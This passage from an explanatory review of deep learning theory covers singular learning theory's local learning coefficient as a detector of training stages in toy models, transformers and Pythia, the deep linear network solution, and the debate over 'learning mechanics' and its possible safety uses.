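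These results describe a Bayesian learner, which considers all possible weights at once and goes through stages that depend on the number of examples. SGD follows a single path through weight space, and its stages unfold over training steps, often on a fixed dataset. Expecting the same stages in ordinary training therefore requires assuming that more steps act like more data, or that SGD ends up in regions roughly as often as expected from their free energy. Lau and colleagues suspect that the LLC influences which solutions SGD finds, but note that the proof covers only Bayesian learning. Levine calls the connection to gradient descent "a central open question".

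The theorems also assume that the loss is analytic, a strict form of smoothness that rules out kinks like the one in ReLU. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) cites growing empirical evidence that SGD finds the more singular solutions, but says that networks with non-analytic units would need a separate theory.

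## Does that measure detect real stages of learning?

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the usual way to test singular learning theory on ordinary training, which is to derive a prediction about stages by treating the optimizer as an idealized Bayesian learner, then check it on networks trained with SGD or Adam. Most tests so far have checked a loose prediction, that the LLC changes when a network learns something new. The clearest prediction of when a switch should happen comes from a model with 18 weights.

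### A dated forecast for a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that compresses six numbers into two and is trained to rebuild the original six. Only one of the inputs is nonzero at a time. The network stores each input as an arrow in the plane, and in the better solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. When the polygon is a pentagon, the network stores only five of the six inputs, and when it is a hexagon, the network stores all six.

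The network is small enough to work out the loss and the learning coefficient λ of these solutions on paper:

| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a positive constant for the unused input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

In the plain pentagon, the two coordinates of the unused arrow and the constant added to the corresponding output are free to vary. The hexagon fixes all three, and each fixed direction adds ½ to λ.

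The free-energy formula says that a Bayesian learner should favour the pentagon when it has little data and switch to the hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, with ten random datasets at each size, and counted the corners in each sample. The switch came between 600 and 700 examples. (Below 400 the samples became hard to classify, so the comparison means little there.)

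They then trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting from weights that would take it through several poor solutions. The loss typically stayed flat, dropped suddenly and went flat again, and the estimated LLC jumped up at each drop. The flat stretches matched solutions they had already classified. But the switch from pentagon to hexagon, whose timing the theory had predicted correctly for the Bayesian learner, never appeared in SGD training. Chen and colleagues think SGD may have a low probability of making the switch at each step.

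The SGD stages are already clearly visible as plateaus in the loss curve. The LLC adds an explanation of why they go from high loss and low complexity to low loss and high complexity. This led to the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis" that every switch in ordinary training has a counterpart in the Bayesian learner, though not every Bayesian switch has a counterpart in ordinary training. The paper's analysis supported the hypothesis for six of the eight SGD switches it listed and was inconclusive for the other two.

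### Reading stages off the LLC curve

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, studied two networks whose true LLC nobody can calculate. One was a language model with two attention layers, no MLPs and 3.4 million weights, trained on about 5 billion tokens of mixed text. The other had 52,000 weights and learned a regression task. Each of its training sequences had its own hidden linear rule and contained up to eight examples generated by that rule. To do well, the model had to work out the rule from the examples, which is a form of in-context learning.

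They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. Wherever the slope was zero or nearly zero, they marked a boundary, and the stretch between two boundaries was a stage. Nothing about the model's behaviour went into this procedure. Only afterwards did they look for changes in behaviour and internal structure:

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
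|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow which |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and began to use position |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | Nothing significant found |
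| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Learned the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the examples |
| Regression 3 and 4 | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | Got worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | Nothing significant found |

Each attention head in a layer determines which earlier tokens to draw information from. An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is A, it attends to the earlier B and predicts B next. This requires two layers. A head in the first layer stores, at each position, which token came just before, and the induction head in the second layer uses this information to find the token that followed A. After stage 4, for example, the model was better at completing an unusual surname, split into several tokens, once the name had appeared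 in the text.

Some of the matches are close. The model came nearest to pure pair statistics around the boundary at step 900, when its score was within 0.3 of the best possible value. Removing token position information made almost no difference before that boundary but harmed the model after it.

The LLC fell in the third language stage and in regression stages 3 and 4. As it fell in the regression model, many weights in the normalization layers shrank toward zero, even though training used no weight decay. Weights of zero there would leave other weights with no effect on the output, which would lower the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues treat this explanation as a conjecture, because it requires the weights to reach exactly zero and other causes may contribute. In 2025, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* reported a similar simplification in one-layer transformers that learned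 to sort numbers. Their attention heads ended up dividing the range of numbers among themselves, with or without weight decay.

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds for each model. The first four language stages appeared in every run, and the last stage split further in three runs. All five regression runs had the same five stages.

The researchers found the stages first and then matched them to behaviour. Induction heads were already known from 2022 work on the same architecture, so the researchers knew what to look for. They also chose the measures of behaviour, and with enough measures some will change near any boundary. A stricter test would choose the measures beforehand and compare the LLC boundaries with arbitrary ones. The boundary positions also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of logarithmic time and the threshold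 for "nearly zero".

### Would the loss or the curvature have shown the same?

Two of the four stage boundaries are clearly visible in the regression model's loss, but the language model's boundaries aren't clear from its loss, which is the best argument for measuring the LLC. However, which stages are visible depends on the loss one plots. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) found that the induction stage stood out in the same language model's loss on computer code. Comparing the model's predictions with those of simpler models, which had no attention layers or only one, highlighted the earlier stages. A researcher has to know what to look for before choosing such a comparison, whereas measuring the LLC doesn't require guessing what the model is learning.

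Curvature is a more familiar alternative. In the regression model, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) and its largest eigenvalues missed three of the four boundaries. They rose with the LLC at first, then started falling around step 20,000 while the LLC was still rising. The trace did better in the language model, where it changed at the boundaries between stages 1 and 2 and between stages 3 and 4, but not between 2 and 3. It kept rising after stage 4, when the LLC had mostly levelled off. Wang and colleagues found the trace easier to tune than the LLC, though it took about as much computation.

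Computing the LLC can take more compute than training the model. For the two-layer language model, estimates across all checkpoints took about 200 GPU hours, compared with about 6 for the training run. With fewer samples per checkpoint, estimates for the repeat runs took only about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips, slightly more than the 1.5 hours of training.

### One attention head at a time

Wang and colleagues adapted the estimator to individual components. If the sampler moves only the weights of one attention head, the result is an LLC for that head. Computing the loss on one kind of text gives an LLC for that kind of text.

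They applied this to the 16 heads of the same language model. The curves started out similar and then diverged, and heads whose curves had similar shapes did similar jobs. A clustering algorithm given only the curves separated the induction heads from heads that mostly memorize common token sequences. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more sequences had a higher LLC at the end of training. The researchers picked the number of clusters by eye, but the clusters from the first run mostly carried over to three further runs.

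This study made testable predictions. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so induction heads should have a higher LLC on code than on general text, and heads that memorize sequences rare in code should have a lower one. Both predictions held. The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on general text but different values on code, so Wang and colleagues predicted that one had specialized in patterns typical of code. They checked this by disabling each head in turn. The examples where performance dropped most without the head predicted to have specialized contained more punctuation and special characters.

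Wang and colleagues also predicted when the two layers would begin to cooperate. They expected this in the third stage, which is roughly where a two-layer model begins to behave differently from a one-layer model. The LLCs suggested that some first-layer heads were switching from simple sequences to supplying information to the second layer. To test this, the researchers cut the connection from those heads to a second-layer head that matches brackets. This increased the loss on nested brackets, and the effect appeared when they expected the heads to change role. The LLC therefore helped them find a structure they hadn't known about, but they found it by examining checkpoints of a finished run, and did not forecast a change in a model that was still training.

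The additional runs also weaken the evidence for the third of the original stages, in which the whole model's LLC falls. Some runs lacked this stage, although the LLCs of the memorizing heads always began to fall after stage 2.

### Reinforcement learning and late generalization

The staircase from the toy model also appeared in reinforcement learning. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent learned to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random place in the others. The agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, fell in steps while the estimated LLC rose in steps, so the regret curve alone would have shown these stages.

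The same is true of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but begins to generalize only much later. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives exact LLCs for small networks with quadratic units, in both the lazy and the feature-learning regimes. The estimated LLC tracked the onset of generalization during training, and its course was related to the severity of the delay across hyperparameters. Test error also shows the onset, by definition, but the LLC could also explain why the network changes solutions, as the free-energy account requires.

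### A billion weights

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the measure against a mechanism they had identified without it. They studied how the billion-weight Pythia model, which has 154 public checkpoints, learns to close nested brackets. By disabling and altering parts of the model, they identified 26 of its 144 heads and MLPs as the circuit for this task. The model learns the task gradually and only in part, reaching 59.5% accuracy on closing brackets in the harder version, so the experiment tests whether the measure follows a mechanism as it forms, not whether it detects sharp stage boundaries.

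The usual sampler failed a basic check. It moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent that also made the sampler ignore the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore kept only samples from a region where the predictions barely changed. Inside it the loss was almost a perfect bowl, and effects beyond curvature typically altered the estimate by about 0.03% at one representative setting. Each direction with curvature μ then contributes

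½ · Tμ / (1 + Tμ)

where T combines the sampler's temperature and the size of the region. At T = 100, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.495, and one with curvature 0.0001 contributes 0.005. In effect the estimate counts steep directions. Because the curvatures had no gap between large and small values, the count kept growing with T, so the model had no single value that one could call its LLC.

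Ji and colleagues tested whether changes in this count from one checkpoint to the next correlated with changes in a component's importance, measured by removing it. The typical rank correlation was 0.47 outside the circuit but only 0.09 inside. They attribute the weak correlation inside the circuit to components becoming more important by strengthening directions that are already steep, which doesn't raise the count. Total curvature correlated more strongly, at 0.51 across all components. Most of that came from a trend shared by the whole model, since the correlation was still 0.50 when a component's own importance was replaced with the median across components.

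On artificial strings of brackets, an LLC estimate for the final model gave a ranking of the components similar to the ranking by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although the researchers had not identified the circuit on such text. The evidence comes from one model and one artificial task.

The LLC has had weaker tests on larger models. Ji and colleagues report that other groups have applied it and related methods to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores another model's answers. None of those studies could check the estimates against an independently established mechanism.

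### Objections and replies

**Most checkpoints are not at a minimum of the loss,** although the LLC is defined at a local minimum. Even so, Lau and colleagues recovered the right coefficients from weights trained by SGD, which need not be exact minima, and Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training when they used a strong enough pull towards the starting weights. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the estimator may be measuring a different landscape, where the current weights are at a minimum. If so, a change in the estimate can still mark a change in the model, but we can no longer use the theorems about λ to interpret the estimate's value.

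**The estimate depends on the sampler's settings.** *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* calls measuring the LLC "extremely non-trivial". In theory, the multiplier nβ in the previous section's estimator should be n/log n, which is about 324,000 for the language model's 5 million training sequences. Hoogland and colleagues replaced n with the batch size of 100, which gives about 22, because the theoretical value requires tiny steps. When Wang and colleagues raised the multiplier to 30 and measured the LLC on several kinds of text, its fall in stage 3 moved from steps 6,500–8,500 to 5,500–8,000 for some kinds and flattened out for others. They attribute this more to the setting than to the text. They also argue that the order of two estimates is probably right even if their sizes aren't. The correct order would be enough to compare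 heads or checkpoints, but nobody can verify the order for a transformer either.

**SGD differs from Bayesian learning.** The clearest example is the toy model, where SGD did not make the one switch whose timing theory had predicted. The falls in the LLC are also a problem, because an ideal Bayesian learner would not have settled in the more complex solution first. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis allows for the missing switch by claiming only that SGD's switches are a subset of the Bayesian ones. *Almost Bayesian*, a 2025 paper, models SGD as diffusion over a fractal landscape, which makes it a Bayesian sampler that can reach some regions more easily than others. A hexagon that SGD rarely reaches would fit this model, but predicting that would require measuring beforehand which regions are hard to reach.

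Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that the theory doesn't explain generalization. The learning coefficient depends on how a model's weights map to functions, and a function with a low coefficient need not be simple in the ordinary sense or suit real data. The lookup table of Lau and colleagues supports him, because it has a lower coefficient than a simple function. His objection weakens the claim that a low LLC explains good performance on new data. It matters less for the work on stages, which only needs the LLC to change when the network's structure changes.

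**Researchers match the stages after training.** *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective" and says that nobody has yet shown that a transition can be predicted before it occurs. In the language model, the closest thing to an early sign came from another measure, which showed that the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from each other's outputs during stage 2, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed any induction. But the researchers knew which heads to watch because they had seen the end of the run.

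### A rival that gives dates

For networks without nonlinear functions, an older theory does forecast both the order and the time of learning. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli published the exact solution for these deep linear networks in 2013. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The relation between inputs and targets then splits into separate components, each with a strength s that one can compute from the data before training. In a two-layer network that starts from small, suitably aligned weights, each component trains on its own. Let a and b be its weights in the two layers, and u = ab the amount learned so far. Gradient descent with small steps gives

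da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)·e^(−2st))

The component is half learned at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). With u₀ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, the forecast for three components is:

| Strength s | Step at which it is half learned | Steps from 10% to 90% learned |
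|---|---|---|
| 4 | 104 | 55 |
| 2 | 190 | 110 |
| 1 | 345 | 220 |

The network learns stronger components earlier and faster, so the loss falls in steps. Everything in the table can be calculated from the data, the size of the initial weights and the learning rate, without a training run. The starting size matters less than a component's strength. Making u₀ ten times smaller delays the weakest component by about 115 steps.

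This solution also suggests an explanation for an earlier measurement. Karkada and colleagues found that networks with changing features learned a component in a time proportional to 1/√λ, where λ was the kernel's eigenvalue, but they didn't derive the exponent. Suppose an input direction has variance λ, and the target is that direction rescaled to variance 1. The strength s is then the covariance between the two, √λ, so the learning time is proportional to 1/√λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. This argument covers only the linear case, and their targets included curved functions.

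The two theories are consistent for linear networks. Each component the network learns raises the rank of the function it computes, and in Aoyagi's formula the LLC rises with the rank. An LLC curve would therefore rise as the loss fell, at times the deep linear solution already predicts. Chen and colleagues see the free-energy formula as a possible general explanation for this increase in complexity, which other researchers have also found in some simple nonlinear models.

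The deep linear solution cannot predict when the language model's stages occur, because there is no known way to compute a strength s for an induction head from raw text. In both this solution and the standard account of Bayesian stages, stages only add complexity, so neither theory predicts the three stages in which the LLC fell. Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation of those three stages an open problem.

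## What do supporters and sceptics conclude, and what does it mean for AI safety?

Researchers who accept the same experimental results disagree about whether those results are the beginnings of a theory. Simon and thirteen colleagues argued in April 2026 that they are. The group was partly judging its own work, since it included Arthur Jacot, who helped introduce the neural tangent kernel, and Jeremy Cohen, whose group found that sharpness hovers at 2/η. The most detailed reply came from a reviewer on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, whose position softened a little over several posts.

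### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect to emerge "learning mechanics", after branches of physics such as classical and statistical mechanics. Gradients move a network through the space of possible weights, much as forces move objects through space, until it settles near a minimum of the loss. Unlike physicists, deep learning researchers know the exact update rule and can record every weight and gradient. The theory is still hard to develop because networks have so many interacting parts and the data has a complicated structure.

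The paper gives five lines of evidence:

- Some simplified models, such as deep linear networks and kernel regression, have exact solutions.
- Limits such as infinite width remove detail. The ideal gas law comes from a limit of infinitely many particles, yet it describes the gas in a real tank.
- A few aggregate quantities follow simple laws, including the power laws for loss and the plateau in sharpness.
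- Theorists can separate some hyperparameters from the rest of training, as muP does for width. Engineers do something similar with the Reynolds number, which tells them whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent without their having to solve for the flow.
- Different networks often end up alike. Two image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

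The last line is the least settled. Studies find that networks' internal representations become more similar as the networks improve, but Simon and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

Supporters want the theory to make quantitative claims that simple, repeatable experiments can check, and they call predicting the scaling exponents from first principles a decisive test. They also want theorists to state where the theory breaks down. They expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks and to work for realistic large ones, but so far most of the close matches between theory and experiment come from small networks.

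### The sceptical case

Until about 2016, many theorists tried to explain deep learning with generalization bounds. Such a bound limits how far test error can exceed training error, and the limit grows with the complexity of the functions the network could learn. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a LessWrong review, describes how Zhang and colleagues undermined this approach. They assigned random labels to the images in standard datasets and trained ordinary networks on them in the usual way. One network reached 95.2% accuracy on its ImageNet training images, although the labels had no pattern to learn.

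A network that has memorized random labels for CIFAR-10 makes no errors on its training images but gets about 90% of new ones wrong, because there are ten classes. A bound on test error that depends only on the training error and the type of network must allow for this. It must therefore also allow a 90% test error for the same network trained on correct labels, so it can't explain why that network does well.

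Newer theories mostly avoid this problem because their predictions, such as the kernel formula for test error, depend on what the network has to learn.

In *Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues, the reviewer accepts that deep learning will have some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. The main complaint is that theorists mostly explain results that experimenters already have. Neural collapse, one of the regularities that Simon and colleagues describe, fits this complaint. Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020 that, by the end of training, a classifier's last hidden layer maps all the images of a class to nearly the same point. The points for different classes form a regular figure, such as an equilateral triangle for three classes. A theoretical explanation followed in 2021.

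Engineers had told the reviewer that academic theory was of no practical use for large language models. The reviewer treats muP as the notable exception, but points out that one can also find its rules by experiment or from a toy model. Imbue, where Simon works, wrote in its summary of Simon and colleagues' work that developers now use muP in production-scale training. The evidence that the largest commercial models use it is indirect.

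The reviewer also objects to the scope of learning mechanics. Its successes concern quantities such as loss, sharpness and the best learning rate. Nothing in it would reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't serve as a rigorous auditing tool. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory works at a low level. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the search for the internal parts that produce a trained network's behaviour) to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect each level to help the others. The reviewer replies that a theory confined to the "physics" would not be a theory of deep learning as a whole.

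### From small successes to large models

Simon and colleagues concede that an account of a large language model is a long way off. They argue that "local theories" of small pieces are already useful, and give hyperparameter scaling, data attribution and some newer optimizers as examples.

A commenter on *the paper that killed deep learning theory* defended this approach with a thought experiment about physicists before the Second World War who want to know whether the sun will destroy the earth. None of their tools explains the sun even approximately, but refining those tools leads to the physics that does. Someone who judged each tool by how much of the sun it explained would have abandoned the work that led to that physics.

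The reviewer thinks the comparison makes deep learning theory look more advanced than it is. Physicists of that period already knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy, and they had laws relating a star's mass, brightness and temperature. Scaling laws may be comparable to those laws, but deep learning theory has almost nothing comparable to what physicists knew about the sun. Nobody can give more than a rudimentary explanation of how training produces a capable system. The reviewer wants much more research on theory, and objects mainly that researchers in learning mechanics have lowered their ambitions too far.

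In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the reviewer became more positive after learning that muP, which they had seen as the achievement of one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang, grew out of earlier work at Google Brain. That work had calculated how signals change in size as they pass through the layers of an untrained network, and Yang combined this approach with the idea of a limit in which features change. The reviewer now credits this tradition with cumulative progress and predictions that experiments confirmed, but still considers a theory of why networks generalize, or of which features they learn, "far from established".

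Other parts of the theory are less connected. A comment in *Wait, you mean many people don’t already see things this way?* describes many findings in the field as isolated explanations for isolated phenomena. Some theories do agree where they overlap, such as the kernel formula and the least-squares account of double descent, but these links are between simplified models and don't show that the theories fit together in a transformer.

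The reviewer gives the best example of small-model research carrying over to large models, and uses it to question whether elaborate mathematics is necessary. Toy models of superposition (the overlap of stored features) led to sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into separate features. According to the reviewer, at least one leading AI company uses variants of them in production. This supports the claim that work on small parts can be useful for large models, although the useful result was a method, not a numerical prediction.

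### Infinite limits and finite networks

Much of the field rests on the assumption that a real network is a rough approximation to an infinite one, in the way that a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. If it holds, making a network larger improves it mainly by reducing the approximation error. Nobody has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely, but Simon and colleagues explain that it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide.

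Pooled networks beat their own infinite-width kernels, but this doesn't prove that finite width helps, because an infinitely wide network can also learn features under muP's scaling. The steady gains from widening transformers under muP fit the hypothesis that wider networks do better. The less reliable gains in mixture-of-experts models fit it less well.

Even if the hypothesis is true, theorists still have to choose the right limit. For example, as a transformer gets deeper, they can multiply each layer's contribution by 1/depth, so that the running total changes smoothly from layer to layer, or by 1/√depth, so that it wanders randomly. Simon and colleagues report that realistic transformers end up with qualitatively different solutions in the two limits, and that it isn't clear which one matters more.

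The amount of data raises a similar problem. An infinitely wide network can fit every example in a fixed training set, so the infinite-width limit can't explain how loss falls with model size. Theorists have to let the data and the model grow together, as they did for least squares. Imbue's summary says that infinite-width approximations are now meaningful at widths of about 10,000. But the paper it summarizes notes that practical widths are far smaller than the datasets, and that the theory behind muP doesn't fully explain why it works so well.

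Critics have also asked whether singular learning theory takes a suitable limit. An older series of posts, *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, argued that classical theory takes the wrong limits and that a useful theory would probably build on singular learning theory. One commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* objected that the free-energy formula holds for a growing number of examples and a fixed network, whereas modern networks have very many weights relative to the data they are trained on. Another replied that the theory describes how the shape of the average loss governs learning from finite data, that physicists routinely use such approximations, and that only experiments can show where the approximation is good enough.

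The critic then narrowed the question to whether the terms the formula keeps are really larger than those it drops. Suppose two solutions have the same loss and their λ values differ by 10. The λ·log n term then differs by 92 at 10,000 examples and by only 184 at 100 million. If the dropped constants differed by 500 in the other direction, the formula would predict the wrong solution until n reached about 5 × 10²¹. In the 18-weight toy model, the dropped terms were evidently small, because the switch came almost where the formula predicted. For large networks, the critic guessed that good generalization appears well before the formula becomes accurate. Neither side had measurements to settle this.

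### Is the missing piece a theory of data?

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argued instead that the theory of the learning process is already sophisticated, so if it still can't explain leading language models, the missing complexity probably lies in the data. In physics, nearly any substance can behave like a gas, but the strength of a piece of metal depends on that particular piece. Deep learning theory has explained general properties like gas behaviour, such as how signals keep a stable size from layer to layer.

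The commenter illustrates the gap with three tasks: writing Ruby code, writing Python code and designing a jet turbine. The first two are obviously more alike, but there is no clear, principled way to work that out from the three loss functions alone.

The reviewer answered that the random-label experiments had already shown in 2016 that theorists can't ignore the data. The reviewer added that they can't ignore the learner either, because what is learned from a dataset also depends on the system being trained. If theories of learning have been of little practical use, the reviewer argued, that is no reason to expect a theory of data to do better. Simon and colleagues say the field needs both kinds of theory, and list a theory of natural data among their open problems.

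The scaling experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues support this last position, because the exponents depended on the training text and apparently also on the parameterization.

### Claims about safety

Simon and colleagues argue that deep learning theory would have three safety benefits, the first being that regulators could better govern systems that scientists can describe clearly. This is plausible, but they give no example of a regulator who has used a theoretical result for this purpose. The best available descriptions, the power laws, relate loss to model size, data and compute, but a regulator would want to know about dangerous abilities, which are harder to forecast than loss.

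The second benefit is support for interpretability. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, that a mechanism is located in identifiable components, that only a few features matter for any one input, and that complex behaviour comes from combinations of simpler parts. Theory could show when each assumption holds. This is mostly a proposal, and so far much of the help has gone from interpretability to theory, as when interpretability researchers discovered induction heads and theorists then tried to model them.

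The most direct evidence of such help comes from singular learning theory, where Wang and colleagues used the LLC to find a bracket-matching structure they hadn't known about. Ji and colleagues' results on the billion-weight Pythia model were less encouraging.

The third benefit is oversight. If AI systems take over much of AI research, some humans will still have to check those systems, and Simon and colleagues argue that a theory people can understand would help them do so. The reviewer found this their weakest reply to sceptics, because it assumes theory is already useful.

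Some researchers also hope to use theory to warn developers when a model is about to change during training. So far, researchers have matched changes in a language model's LLC to new abilities only once training was over. A change in the LLC could still show developers when to examine a model more closely, though not what had changed in the model.

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares the situation in AI to the Industrial Revolution, when engineers needed a science of steam engines to prevent disasters. He hopes that singular learning theory will help people interpret trained models and choose training data that produces the behaviour they want. Data attribution based on the kernel theory gives some support to the second hope, but choosing data to produce a particular behaviour is harder than tracing an answer back to the training examples behind it.

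muP, the theory's clearest practical success, has little to offer here. A commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* remarked that it only keeps the sizes of activations stable, and the reviewer agreed that it isn't relevant to safety by itself.

A prediction from theory could also support a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The prediction would have to concern harmful behaviour and have a known margin of error. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss falls short of this, because even a perfect forecast of the loss wouldn't have shown whether the model could help someone carry out an attack.
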